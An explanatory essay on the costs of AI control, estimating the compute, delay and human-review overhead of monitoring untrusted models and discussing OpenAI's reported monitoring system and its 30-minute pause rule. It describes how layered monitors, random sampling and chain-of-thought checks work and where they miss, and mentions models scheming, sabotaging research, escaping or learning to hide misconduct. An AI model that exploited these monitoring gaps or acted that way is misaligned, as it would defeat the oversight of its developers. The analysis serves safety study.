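# The running cost of AI control: what checking an untrusted model costs, and whether developers will pay it

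## Why a developer would accept a running cost for safety

AI control is a way of using an AI model whose aims its developer cannot verify. The developer assumes that the model may have harmful aims and adds checks that should prevent it from doing damage if it does. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023, according to *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that a member of the Redwood team co-wrote. AI alignment, the older and larger field, is the attempt to give a model acceptable aims to begin with. Developers do most of their alignment work before release, whereas control checks cost money for as long as the model runs.

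### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety call this an alignment tax, or safety tax. The usual definition, given on the online forum LessWrong, is the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. That cost may be developers' time, computing or lost performance as well as money. Nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version if the tax is zero, but if aligning the system would destroy all of its performance, the developer must either deploy it unaligned or go without. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between. Strictly, control falls outside this definition, since checks do not align the model, but the term can easily be extended to any extra cost of making or using an AI system safely, which would include the cost of checks.

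Machine-learning papers often define the tax more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general set of tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses "safety cost" for the usefulness that a model loses on harmless requests, and notes that earlier work used "safety tax" only for lost reasoning ability. These definitions all measure damage to the model itself, so a model could have no tax under any of them even if the checks around it doubled the cost of running it.

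In a 2020 talk cited in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, either by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate so that they pay together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align, until developers would accept the extra cost without much persuasion. For AI control, paying the tax means budgeting for computing and reviewers' hours, and reducing it means designing cheaper checks.

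### A cost that returns with every task

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who supply feedback. Leike roughly guessed that aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3 that was better at following instructions, took 5–20% of GPT-3's own development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a raw model into one fit to release. That took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for later models, once the team could reuse its data and code.

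Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed at inference (running a trained model to produce output) to make up for it. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at inference to regain the lost score, the tax is T%. Always producing two answers and keeping the better one is a 100% tax. He puts the tax for producing four answers on one task in ten at 40%, though by the rule of his first example it should be 30%, because the model would have produced the first of the four answers anyway.

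Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier made a similar distinction for a different purpose, to assess whether a safe system could compete with unsafe rivals. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance (how well the system does the relevant tasks), cost (how much it takes to build or operate) and date (how soon it can exist). Which of them matters depends on the kind of competition. If the first developer past some threshold gains a decisive lead, a project with a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI systems take over the economy gradually, over decades, price and quality decide the outcome and dates hardly matter.

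Checks at inference sit awkwardly in both lists.

| What the developer gives up | Leike's tax | Kokotajlo's competitiveness | What a check at inference adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | Performance | Performance | Good work lost or replaced when a check flags it |
| Money | Development, mostly before release | Cost, to build or operate | Computing on each task, reviewers' hours on some |
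| Time | Time to deployment, before release | Date | Waiting, on each task that a check holds up |

Checking a trained model does not change its abilities, so it imposes no performance tax in the ordinary sense, only in Leike's converted sense. Reviewers' pay resembles a development tax, but Leike's development taxes end when the model is ready. Delay can also continue after that point, since a company can release a checked model on the planned day and still have to wait for the checks on each day's work. Kokotajlo's cost category includes operating expenses but combines them with the expense of building the model.

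One-time and running costs behave differently as use grows. If a safety measure costs F once and c on every task, its average cost over n tasks is F/n + c per task, and only the first term shrinks as n rises. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safety training. That comes to one cent a task over a billion tasks, and a tenth of a cent over ten billion. A check that costs one cent a task also comes to $10 million over the first billion tasks, but over ten billion it comes to $100 million.

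The running cost of safety checks is easier to accept if the price of running models keeps falling. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the economics of the AI race, describes the AI industry as having very high fixed costs and a cost per additional piece of work that approaches zero. Automated checks would then get cheaper along with the work they cover, but human reviewers' time would not. Over time, human review should therefore make up a growing part of what a developer spends on checking, unless the developer sends reviewers a smaller share of the work.

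### Why put the checks around the strongest model

A developer could avoid much of this cost by building a different kind of system that people understand better and that needs less watching, but many researchers doubt that anybody would use it. Their doubt rests on the view, put most bluntly by Sutton (2019) in *The Bitter Lesson*, that over seventy years of research, general methods using computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building human knowledge into a system gives an advantage only while the available computation stays fixed, which it never does for long. A safer design that depended on restricted or hand-built parts would therefore start out weaker and fall further behind each year, and users would choose the stronger product. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* argues that if today's methods may be enough for human-level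 AI within two decades or so, safety researchers have to modify those methods, and the result must still compete. Checks around the strongest available model meet that condition better than a new design would, because the developer trains the model it would have trained anyway.

Sutton's essay is about which research methods succeed. The claim that safer means weaker goes beyond the essay, and it has exceptions. Leike reports that in OpenAI's evaluations people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, so in that case alignment training made the product much better. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reports experiments on suppressing cues that let a model tell an evaluation from ordinary use. In several settings this reduced usefulness only slightly, though results varied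 from model to model, and the paper calls alignment costs "contingent rather than inevitable". It adds that such interventions cannot in general certify that a model is aligned. Alignment training may well work with little loss of usefulness, but a developer has no sure way to tell whether it has worked.

### What the arrangement is, and what it costs

In outline, an untrusted model (a capable one whose aims the developer cannot verify) does the work. A trusted model, usually older and weaker, reads the work and flags anything that looks dangerous. The system redoes doubtful work, and people inspect a small share. The trusted model will make mistakes because it is less capable, but the developer only needs to be confident that it is not pursuing an aim of its own. CSET compares this to companies requiring a colleague's approval for sensitive actions to guard against dishonest staff.

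In a second essay, *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Leike points out that many AI companies already run classifiers over their customers' traffic to catch misuse. Those classifiers look for harmful users rather than suspicious behaviour by the model, and companies choose small models for the job because they are cheap, whereas control needs models that the developer trusts. Still, a company that already checks for misuse has some idea of how to check a model for suspicious behaviour.

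People cannot read everything that AI models produce. CSET gives the example of a company with thousands of agents (AI models that act on their own) continuously writing code and running experiments, far too much for its staff to approve step by step. In *AI Control*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Phuong expects that within a few years AI companies will have agents working alone for days at a time with access to sensitive internal systems, and too many of them for meaningful human oversight.

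Checking an untrusted model takes computing power, time and human labour, and makes the system less useful. The trusted model uses computing power to read the work, and the system uses more whenever it produces work a second time. Checks delay any work that has to wait for them to finish. Reviewers must understand the work well enough to judge it, so their labour is skilled and scarce. Checks will also sometimes stop harmless work, and what replaces it may be worse. A developer can to some extent choose among these burdens. For example, handing every flagged task to a weaker model instead of a person saves reviewers' hours but lowers quality.

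Even people who favour checks disagree about how much they cost in total. Leike writes that monitors are cheap and have "basically no downside", and expects only some of the other techniques to reduce usefulness. CSET, by contrast, describes varying levels of friction in daily research work and a frequent trade-off between security, the agent's performance and the demand on skilled reviewers. It also thinks that companies in a race will find any added cost hard to justify. Neither gives a figure for the total. They may both be right, if monitors are cheap to run but responding to their alarms is expensive.

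### The case for paying

Developers have a reason to accept the cost because nobody can yet verify a model's aims. They adjust a trained model so that it gives good outputs more often and bad ones less often, but as CSET explains, they cannot tell from this whether they have removed a dangerous tendency or only made it rarer. Testing, like a background check on a new employee, screens out some problems, but an agent may behave differently once it works in a real environment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports more optimism than before, partly because models have improved in steps, and quotes Leike as saying that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally". Even on that view, developers need safeguards at each step.

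A model that keeps 80% of its value under checks is worth a fifth less to the developer than it would be in unrestricted use, but that 80% is still a gain over not using the model at all. Proponents of control usually compare checked use with no use, which is sound for anyone who would otherwise refrain. CSET gives the example of government bodies and high-reliability industries, which may have no other safe way to adopt the most advanced systems. The argument is much less persuasive to a company that would deploy the model regardless. Such a company compares use with and without checks, so it counts only the lost fifth, unless it takes the risk seriously enough to put a price on it.

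Proponents also present the cost as temporary. Leike describes the hope that developers can use controlled models for alignment research while alignment methods are still inadequate, and that this research will lead to models that deserve more trust. Developers can bear a heavy tax on this work because they do not sell it, whereas he thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. In his example, the computing for automated alignment research comes to 1% of the cost of developing a new system, so a tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11% of the development cost. He warns that this holds only if the tax does not rise much from one generation of models to the next, since otherwise it compounds.

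Developers may stop paying for control because better methods make the checks unnecessary, or because the checks no longer work. Phuong considers control the most effective near-term approach to misaligned models but says that it does not solve the problem of misaligned superintelligence. Redwood's researchers agree. Control depends on a fairly small gap in ability between the model doing the work and the people and trusted models checking it, and they expect it to be impossible to ensure safety this way with "wildly superintelligent" systems.

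### The objection that checks breed complacency

Checks do not change a model's aims, however good they are. Leike accepts control as a second safeguard, in case a model is less aligned than its developer believes. He does not accept it as a reason to use models that the developer already knows are insufficiently aligned, because nobody can say with confidence how much safety the checks add. He advises developers to build models they can trust instead.

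*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, a March 2025 essay that its author, Jan Kulveit, describes as mostly a guess, argues that without control, society would still stop most of the misbehaving systems that control stops, and would be frightened by them. With control, the public hears only that a company's safety systems worked as designed. In the comments, Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the ten-year flood but not the fifty-year one, so people see a dry riverbank and build houses on it. He also points to aviation, where, by his account, states made safety a matter of public regulation only after people had died.

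A defender of control replied there that looking for bad behaviour should produce more evidence than not looking. Most of the failures that worry him, such as a model quietly spoiling research inside a company, would never be visible from outside, so without checks there would be no warning. He added that checks lengthen the period in which people can get useful work from models with bad aims, and that developers can study each case they catch to understand what went wrong in training. Kulveit answered that evidence held by a company's safety team does not necessarily reach the public, and that he doubts a company would shut anything down because of it. The defender has the stronger argument about internal failures, because failures that nobody sees cannot alarm anyone. But control works as a source of warning only if companies disclose what they catch, or at least act on it, and checks cannot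 make them do either.

People also disagree about whether it is worth using control to gain time. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that deliberate scheming by early powerful models is a small part of the danger. He thinks a more likely failure is that those models produce alignment research that looks right but is wrong, and that people then rely on it. Others object that developers would use controlled models to speed up the race to superintelligence at least as much as they would use them for safety. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that this last objection applies to most plans that don't include a pause in development, and that control is one research direction and has never been presented as a complete plan. In response to Wentworth, he argued that preventing early models from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable on almost any view of what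 comes later. Wentworth expects such scheming to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth says the two have not yet debated this point.

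## How much extra computing the checks need

Computing is the easiest of these costs to measure, because the work, the checker's reading of it and any second attempt all run on similar hardware, and each has a price. Overhead is the extra cost of the checks divided by the cost of the work they cover.

### The formula

Take the cost of doing a task once, without checks, as 1, and state every other cost as a share of it. A checker reads every task, so its cost counts in full. It flags only some tasks, and on those the system does two more things: it has the work done again, and it runs a closer, more expensive check. So:

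overhead = first check + share flagged × (redoing the work + closer check)

Here is an example with invented numbers. The first check uses a tenth as much computing as the task and flags one task in twenty. Redoing the work takes as much computing as doing it the first time, and the closer check takes half as much as the task.

0.10 + 0.05 × (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.175

The overhead is 17.5%, so a task that cost $1.00 without checks costs about $1.18 on average with them. The first check makes up 10 points of that and the response to flags makes up 7.5. This balance shifts quickly as the checker flags more:

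| Share flagged | First check | Response to flags | Overhead | Overhead if the system also checks each new attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 1.5% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 75% | 85% | 170% |

The first check and the follow-up on flagged tasks use equal amounts of computing when the checker flags about one task in fifteen (0.10 ÷ 1.5). Above that rate, a developer gains more from a more accurate checker than from one that uses less computing. If the checker flags 20% of tasks, halving the computing for the first check reduces overhead by 5 percentage points, while halving the number of flags reduces it by 15.

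The last column drops the assumption that the second attempt always passes. Instead, the system checks every new attempt and flags it at the same rate as before. Each attempt uses 1 unit of computing plus the first check, and a flagged attempt also needs a closer check before the system starts over. The total computing for a task is (1 + first check + share flagged × closer check) ÷ (1 − share flagged). Dropping the assumption hardly matters when 5% of attempts are flagged, but it doubles the overhead when 50% are. Real overhead would probably be somewhat higher, since a task that is flagged once is more likely than average to be flagged again.

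Nearly all of the flags will be false alarms if harmful actions are rare. If one task in 10,000 is harmful and the checker flags 5% of the harmless ones, it raises about 500 false alarms for each harmful task. The share flagged is then practically the same thing as the false alarm rate, and the developer is paying to redo and re-examine work that was fine to begin with. (The formula covers computing only. If people examine the flagged work, their time comes on top.)

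### Why agents cost more to check than chatbots

The formula uses a single figure for the computing the first check needs, but that amount depends on how much the checker has to read and how often. For a chatbot, the checker reads a question and an answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and a step that looks harmless on its own may look suspicious when the checker has also read the earlier steps. The checker also needs much of what the agent read, such as files, web pages and error messages.

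If the checker rereads the whole history after every step, the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, reading the history once at the end covers 100,000 tokens, while rereading it after every step covers 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000, or 5.05 million.

Although the agent also rereads its own history, the two costs don't grow at the same rate, so the percentage changes. Providers store the results of processing earlier text, which makes it much cheaper for the same model to reuse that text. A different model cannot use those stored results and has to build up its own.

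Suppose the agent's model costs 1 unit for each new token it reads, 0.1 for each token it has already processed and 5 for each token it writes. The checker is a smaller model that costs a tenth as much per token. These prices are also invented, and the calculations leave out the user's request and whatever the checker writes.

| What the checker reads | Tokens read | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
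| One chatbot answer, once | 1,000 | 2% |
| A 100-step session, once at the end | 100,000 | 1% |
| The session so far, every ten steps | 550,000 | 6% |
| The session so far, at every step, with its own stored results | 5,050,000 | 6% |
| The session so far, at every step, from scratch | 5,050,000 | 51% |

Long sessions are expensive to check when the checker rereads them, and a developer can limit the rereading by checking less often or by storing the checker's earlier work.

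OpenAI has moved towards more frequent checks. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its own reasoning models, to review its internal coding agents' sessions after they had ended. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that by October it was checking its most sensitive work at the end of every turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work to free up space. It was also moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the same system, adds that the reviewing model gets the same context the agent had when it acted. All else equal, each of these changes means more reading than a single review at the end of a session.

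### Why cheap screening comes first

Most of what an agent does is routine, so having a capable model read all of it would be wasteful. A developer can run a much cheaper detector first and have the capable model read only what the detector flags. This saves money whenever the detector costs less than the reading it prevents.

Suppose a reviewing model costs 10% of the task, as before, and a detector costs 0.5%. The detector picks out a tenth of the activity, and the developer also sends on a random 5% of the rest, in case the detector has missed something. The reviewer then reads 14.5% of the activity, and the two together cost 0.005 + 0.145 × 0.10, or just under 2% of the task. (Invented numbers again, but the saving is large for almost any plausible ones.)

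OpenAI's system follows this pattern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to "increasingly sophisticated and high-compute automated investigators". Such classifiers need little extra computing, partly because they use numbers the working model has already computed, so the text doesn't have to be processed again. OpenAI's follow-up of October 29, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), lists the later layers as a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit, the investigative agent can reconstruct a sequence of events and run code to examine the evidence. Doing that for every task would take far too much computing.

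The random 5% in the example comes from this system too. According to Diario TI, OpenAI tunes its detectors to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result, but is still evaluating whether they pick up unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour. It therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the detectors let through. Even if the detectors never raised a false alarm, the reviewer would have to read at least 5% of the traffic. But the reviewer has only a one in twenty chance of seeing something the detectors miss.

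OpenAI does not accept that risk for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) or for any internal use of Codex, its coding agent. These skip the detectors and go straight to the reviewing model. By the formula, they should be among the workloads that need the most computing to monitor, relative to their size.

### OpenAI's estimate of 20%

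On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that the overhead of its new monitoring was "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and that this overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. The figure is valuable because a leading developer reported it for a system in actual use, but it is easy to misread.

OpenAI required the monitoring for two groups of workloads. The first was all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The second was all inference with tools on Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI added the second group after deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The condition about tools matters because a model that only produces text can do less damage and takes less computing to check. Help Net Security's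 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) states this condition correctly for both groups, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says the system covers all inference with Astra.

The 20% is a share of the monitored inference, which is only part of OpenAI's computing. If the monitored work made up a tenth of all the company's computing, the monitors would add 2% to the total, and if it made up half, they would add 10%. The Next Web points out that OpenAI did not give the proportion. In a monitored reinforcement learning run, the 20% applies only to the inference that produces the model's attempts, and not to the computing the developer uses to adjust the model in response. If the attempts took 60% of a run's computing, monitoring them would add 12% to the run's total. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que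 las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says that AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems, but the article explains that OpenAI did not claim this about its chips, budget or researchers.

The figure is also OpenAI's own current estimate. The company gives no method, range or breakdown by workload, and the press reports repeat the number without any outside check. Readers can't tell how far above 20% the figure rises for the workloads that need the most checking, or how the total divides between detectors and investigations. The estimate deserves wide error bars because it is rough and OpenAI had only just expanded the system, though the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the figure or play it down, since it says it will absorb the cost itself.

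The estimate probably leaves out the computing needed to redo flagged work, which the formula includes. NDTV Profit reports that when a monitor flags a piece of work during training, OpenAI keeps it in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, so that the model does not learn to hide misconduct. That work is not redone, so a developer that used the same monitors but replaced flagged work would need more extra computing than OpenAI does. In the invented example, the overhead without redoing would be 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 12.5% instead of 17.5%.

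OpenAI's October post supplied the details it had promised in August, but neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI reports a new cost figure from it. By the end of October, monitoring had expanded to all internal Codex traffic and most workloads on models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Diario TI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. The total computing used for monitoring has presumably risen as a result. The percentage could have risen or fallen, since ordinary use may take less computing to check than training runs, while more frequent reviews take more. The 20% is best read as a figure for August 2026 and for the workloads that OpenAI was monitoring then.

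The nearest published comparison is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous help from a model, such as with chemical weapons. Anthropic reported a computing overhead of 23.7% for the first version in 2025 and about 1% for a successor in 2026, which also runs a lightweight detector first. The drop shows how much computing good engineering can save, but it doesn't predict how much computing control will need, because control guards against the model itself rather than its users.

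### Will falling prices remove the tax?

If all computing prices fall by the same proportion, automated checks cost less but still add the same percentage to the cost of a task. For example, if a task costs $1.00 and its checks cost 17.5 cents, halving prices reduces these costs to 50 cents and 8.75 cents, so the overhead is still 17.5%. A rival that skips the checks also pays the lower prices, so its relative cost advantage doesn't change.

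ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index of token prices that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on September 5. Three months is a short period, and an average of this kind can fall because buyers switch to cheaper models as well as because sellers cut prices. Even with cheaper tokens, OpenAI's researchers were each using around $600 worth a day, and some more than $7,000, while Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in four months. At an overhead of 20%, monitoring would add about $120 a day for the typical OpenAI researcher and more than $1,400 for the heaviest users. The 20% comes from training and evaluation, so these amounts only indicate the scale. If use grows faster than prices fall, a developer will spend more on checks even though each check gets cheaper.

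The percentage falls only if the checker gets cheaper faster than the worker does. There is some reason to expect this. The research institute Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Developers want the strongest available model to do the work, and they pay whatever the newest one costs. If recognising dangerous behaviour takes only a fixed level of ability, the checker can stay at that level and become cheaper as prices fall.

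Even then, the overhead would not fall to zero. Suppose the worker's price stays the same and both checks in the original example cost a tenth as much. The overhead is then 0.01 + 0.05 × (1.0 + 0.05), or about 6%. Five of those six percentage points come from redoing flagged work at the worker's price, so lowering the overhead much further would require fewer false alarms.

Much of the fall in the price of a given ability comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. For control in particular, a developer can use such a model as its checker only if it trusts the model. A developer that keeps its old checker still saves money from better hardware and software, but not from better models.

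The checker may not be able to stay at a fixed level. If it has to improve each time the worker does, its price may never fall relative to the worker's. *Monitoring monitorability* found that a weak model gets better at monitoring a stronger agent when it uses more computing on each case. Extra computing helped more when the weak model could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A developer may therefore be able to keep a weaker checker for longer, but only by using more computing on each case, which makes the first check a larger share of the total cost.

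Another option is to make the worker easier to check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that its reasoning is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing, and OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax". The checks then add to this higher total. If the easier-to-check model uses 10% more computing and the checks add 17.5% to that, the total is 1.10 × 1.175, or about 29% more than the original model without checks. This is worthwhile only if the clearer reasoning lets the developer use a much cheaper checker or reduces false alarms.

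Both methods depend on models continuing to write out reasoning that a checker can use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on November 10, studied two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes there. Better base models and some design changes improved the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over it. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. If so, a checker will learn less from each page it reads, and developers will have to accept more mistakes or spend more on each check, which would raise the overhead at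 any token price.

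## How checks slow the work down

A check that adds little to the computing bill can still delay the work for a long time. An automatic check adds seconds to a step, and a step that needs a person's approval waits minutes or hours. These delays recur with every task. Testing a model before anyone may use it happens once per model, but it can add weeks to the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that models like Astra now go through before even OpenAI's own staff may use them.

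### Checking before or after the step

A blocking check has to finish before the work can continue. A check after the fact runs once the work is done, so it doesn't delay the work, but any problem it finds has already happened.

Companies already offer two options for ordinary chatbots: finishing the checks before users see any text, or showing text before the checks finish. In OpenAI's documentation for a set of safety filters, *Streaming vs Blocking*, the default is blocking, which means every filter finishes before the user sees any of the answer. The alternative, which OpenAI labels "fast but less safe", shows the answer while the model is still writing it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* suggests the later filter for uses such as internal development tools, provided that the customer can handle late warnings and remove text that users have already seen.

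An agent's actions are much harder to undo than a chatbot's text. A program can take a sentence off the screen, but it may not be able to restore a deleted database or recall a file sent outside the company. Whether a step should wait for a check therefore depends on what the step does. A developer can let the agent read files without waiting and hold only the steps that are hard to reverse until they have been checked.

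According to the website Claw Times, OpenAI's Codex generally needs approval only to go beyond a restricted area, for instance to make a network call. In the default mode, every such request stops the session until the user answers. In another mode, a second agent approves low-risk actions and blocks high-risk ones, which presumably takes seconds instead of however long the user takes to notice the request.

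In March 2026, OpenAI reviewed its own coding agents' interactions within 30 minutes of the end of each one, according to IT Brief UK. An agent that takes ten seconds a step can take 180 more steps in that time. The article adds that faster reviews would improve security and could eventually allow checks before an action instead of afterwards. Checking beforehand would catch harm earlier, but the agent would have to wait for each verdict.

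### Two hundred steps

Suppose an agent needs 200 steps of 10 seconds each to finish a task (all the numbers here are invented). Without checks, the task takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. A blocking check of 2 seconds on every step adds 400 seconds. Sending two of the steps to a person, with a 15-minute wait for each answer, adds another 1,800 seconds. The task now takes 4,200 seconds, or 70 minutes, and the two human waits account for more than four fifths of the delay.

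The calculation has the same form as the one for computing:

delay per step = automatic check + share sent to a person × wait for the person

The average delay here is 2 + 0.01 × 900, or 11 seconds for each 10-second step. For human reviews to add no more delay than the automatic checks, the system would have to send people at most one step in 450 instead of one in 100. Halving the number of steps sent to people would save 900 seconds on the task, compared with 200 seconds from halving the time each automatic check takes.

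Fifteen minutes is also fairly optimistic, since it assumes that a reviewer is free and awake. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that when the monitor for misaligned behaviour pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If a customer's own software is calling the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that its safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. People are least likely to be watching those tasks, so an agent left running overnight could pause after ten minutes and do nothing more until morning.

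### What more computers can and cannot shorten

More hardware shortens some checks. If four classifiers each need two seconds to read the same step, running them side by side takes two seconds instead of eight, and several copies of a checker can divide a long file between them. But the agent needs the result of each step before it can begin the next, and a checker can't read a step until the agent has written it. If every step has a blocking check, the 200 checks must run one after another, however many computers the developer owns. Extra computers would let the developer run a hundred such tasks at once, but each would still take 2,400 seconds with the automatic checks alone.

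A developer can avoid part of this delay by letting the agent start its next step while the checker reads the previous one. A two-second check then finishes before the ten-second step does, and the whole task takes about 2,002 seconds. But the agent starts each step before the checker has finished with the previous one, so this method suits only steps that are easy to undo.

Waiting for a person does not have to leave hardware idle either, because the computers can work on other tasks. It does delay individual results, and how much that matters depends on who needs them. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes researchers who commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. An extra half hour makes no difference to them if the batch still finishes overnight. OpenAI expects its faster service to let them fit several rounds into a working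 day instead, which would make every delay matter. In eight hours, one agent can finish the 200-step task 14 times without checks, 12 times with the automatic checks, and 6 times with both the automatic checks and the human waits.

Faster models make this problem worse. The same announcement says that Ultrafast runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard service. If the agent in the example sped up that much while the checks stayed as they were, the delays would dwarf the work:

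| | Agent at 10 seconds a step | Agent 14 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The work itself | 2,000 s | 143 s |
| Automatic checks | 400 s | 400 s |
| Two waits for a person | 1,800 s | 1,800 s |
| Total | 4,200 s | 2,343 s |
| Total compared with no checks | 2.1 times | 16 times |

The last column is an extreme case. Agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs to run, which a faster model does not shorten, and the developer could put the checker on fast hardware too. At 14 times the speed, the automatic checks would take 29 seconds, and the two waits for a person would make up over 90% of the total.

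### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI limits how long people may take to decide on the most serious alerts. Under the procedure it announced in August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority and goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the flag is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as an immediate pause of the training run or evaluation.

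Under the rule, activity can continue while the teams investigate, so the monitor is not a blocking check. If the alert and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes, a real violation could continue for an hour after the system first detects it, although the teams are presumably free to pause the activity sooner. OpenAI accepts this risk to avoid stopping work at every serious alert.

The rule will also sometimes stop harmless work, because teams have to pause even when they are unsure whether there was a violation. If they paused only after someone had confirmed a violation, they would stop few harmless runs, but a harmful one could continue for as long as the investigation lasted.

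A pause can waste a lot of training time because it may stop an entire run over the behaviour of one agent. If a run produced ten false top-priority alerts a month and the teams cleared eight in time, the other two would each cause a pause. If each pause lasted six hours, the run would lose 12 hours, or 1.7% of the month. If the teams cleared only five, it would lose 30 hours, or about 4%. These numbers are also invented, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of such alerts or the usual length of a pause. Still, the rule probably wastes little time if false alarms are rare or easy to recognise, and much more if a flag takes 40 minutes to understand instead of 20.

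### What customers pay for speed

AI companies sell the same model at several speeds, so their prices give a rough market value for time. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists rates for GPT-6.2 Astra as of November 2026, and OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* explains the discount for work that can wait a day. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces Google's terms for its Gemini models. For Anthropic's models, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* gives the launch price of fast mode, and Adi (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, gives a later price.

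| Service | Speed or waiting time | Price compared with standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.6 | Up to 2.5 times faster | Up to 6 times |
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 5 | Up to 2.5 times faster | 2 times |
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6.2 Astra | The fastest tier | 3 times, rising to 6 in March 2027 |
| OpenAI Fast, GPT-6.2 Astra | Faster than standard | 2 times |
| Google Priority | Seconds | 1.75 to 2 times |
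| OpenAI background request | Within 2 hours | 30% off |
| OpenAI background request | Within 8 hours | 40% off |
| OpenAI Batch | Up to 24 hours | 50% off |
| Google Flex | Target of 1 to 15 minutes | 50% off |
| Google Batch | Up to 24 hours | 50% off |

These prices imply a cost per minute of delay. If the 2,000-second task costs $10 at the standard rate, a service that charges double and works 2.5 times faster finishes it in 800 seconds for $20. The customer pays an extra $10 to save 20 minutes, so anyone who buys the service values the time at 50 cents a minute or more. At 50 cents a minute, the 400 seconds of automatic checks cost $3.33 and the two waits for a human cost $15. The computing for the checks, at the 17.5% overhead calculated earlier, would cost $1.75. For a customer in a hurry, the delay could easily cost ten times as much as the computing.

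Delay costs a patient customer very little. Someone who agrees to wait up to two hours for 30% off a $10 job saves $3, or 2.5 cents a minute if the wait lasts the full two hours. At that rate, all the delays in the example together cost about 92 cents. The two customers' valuations of the same delay differ by a factor of 20, so no single price of latency applies to everyone.

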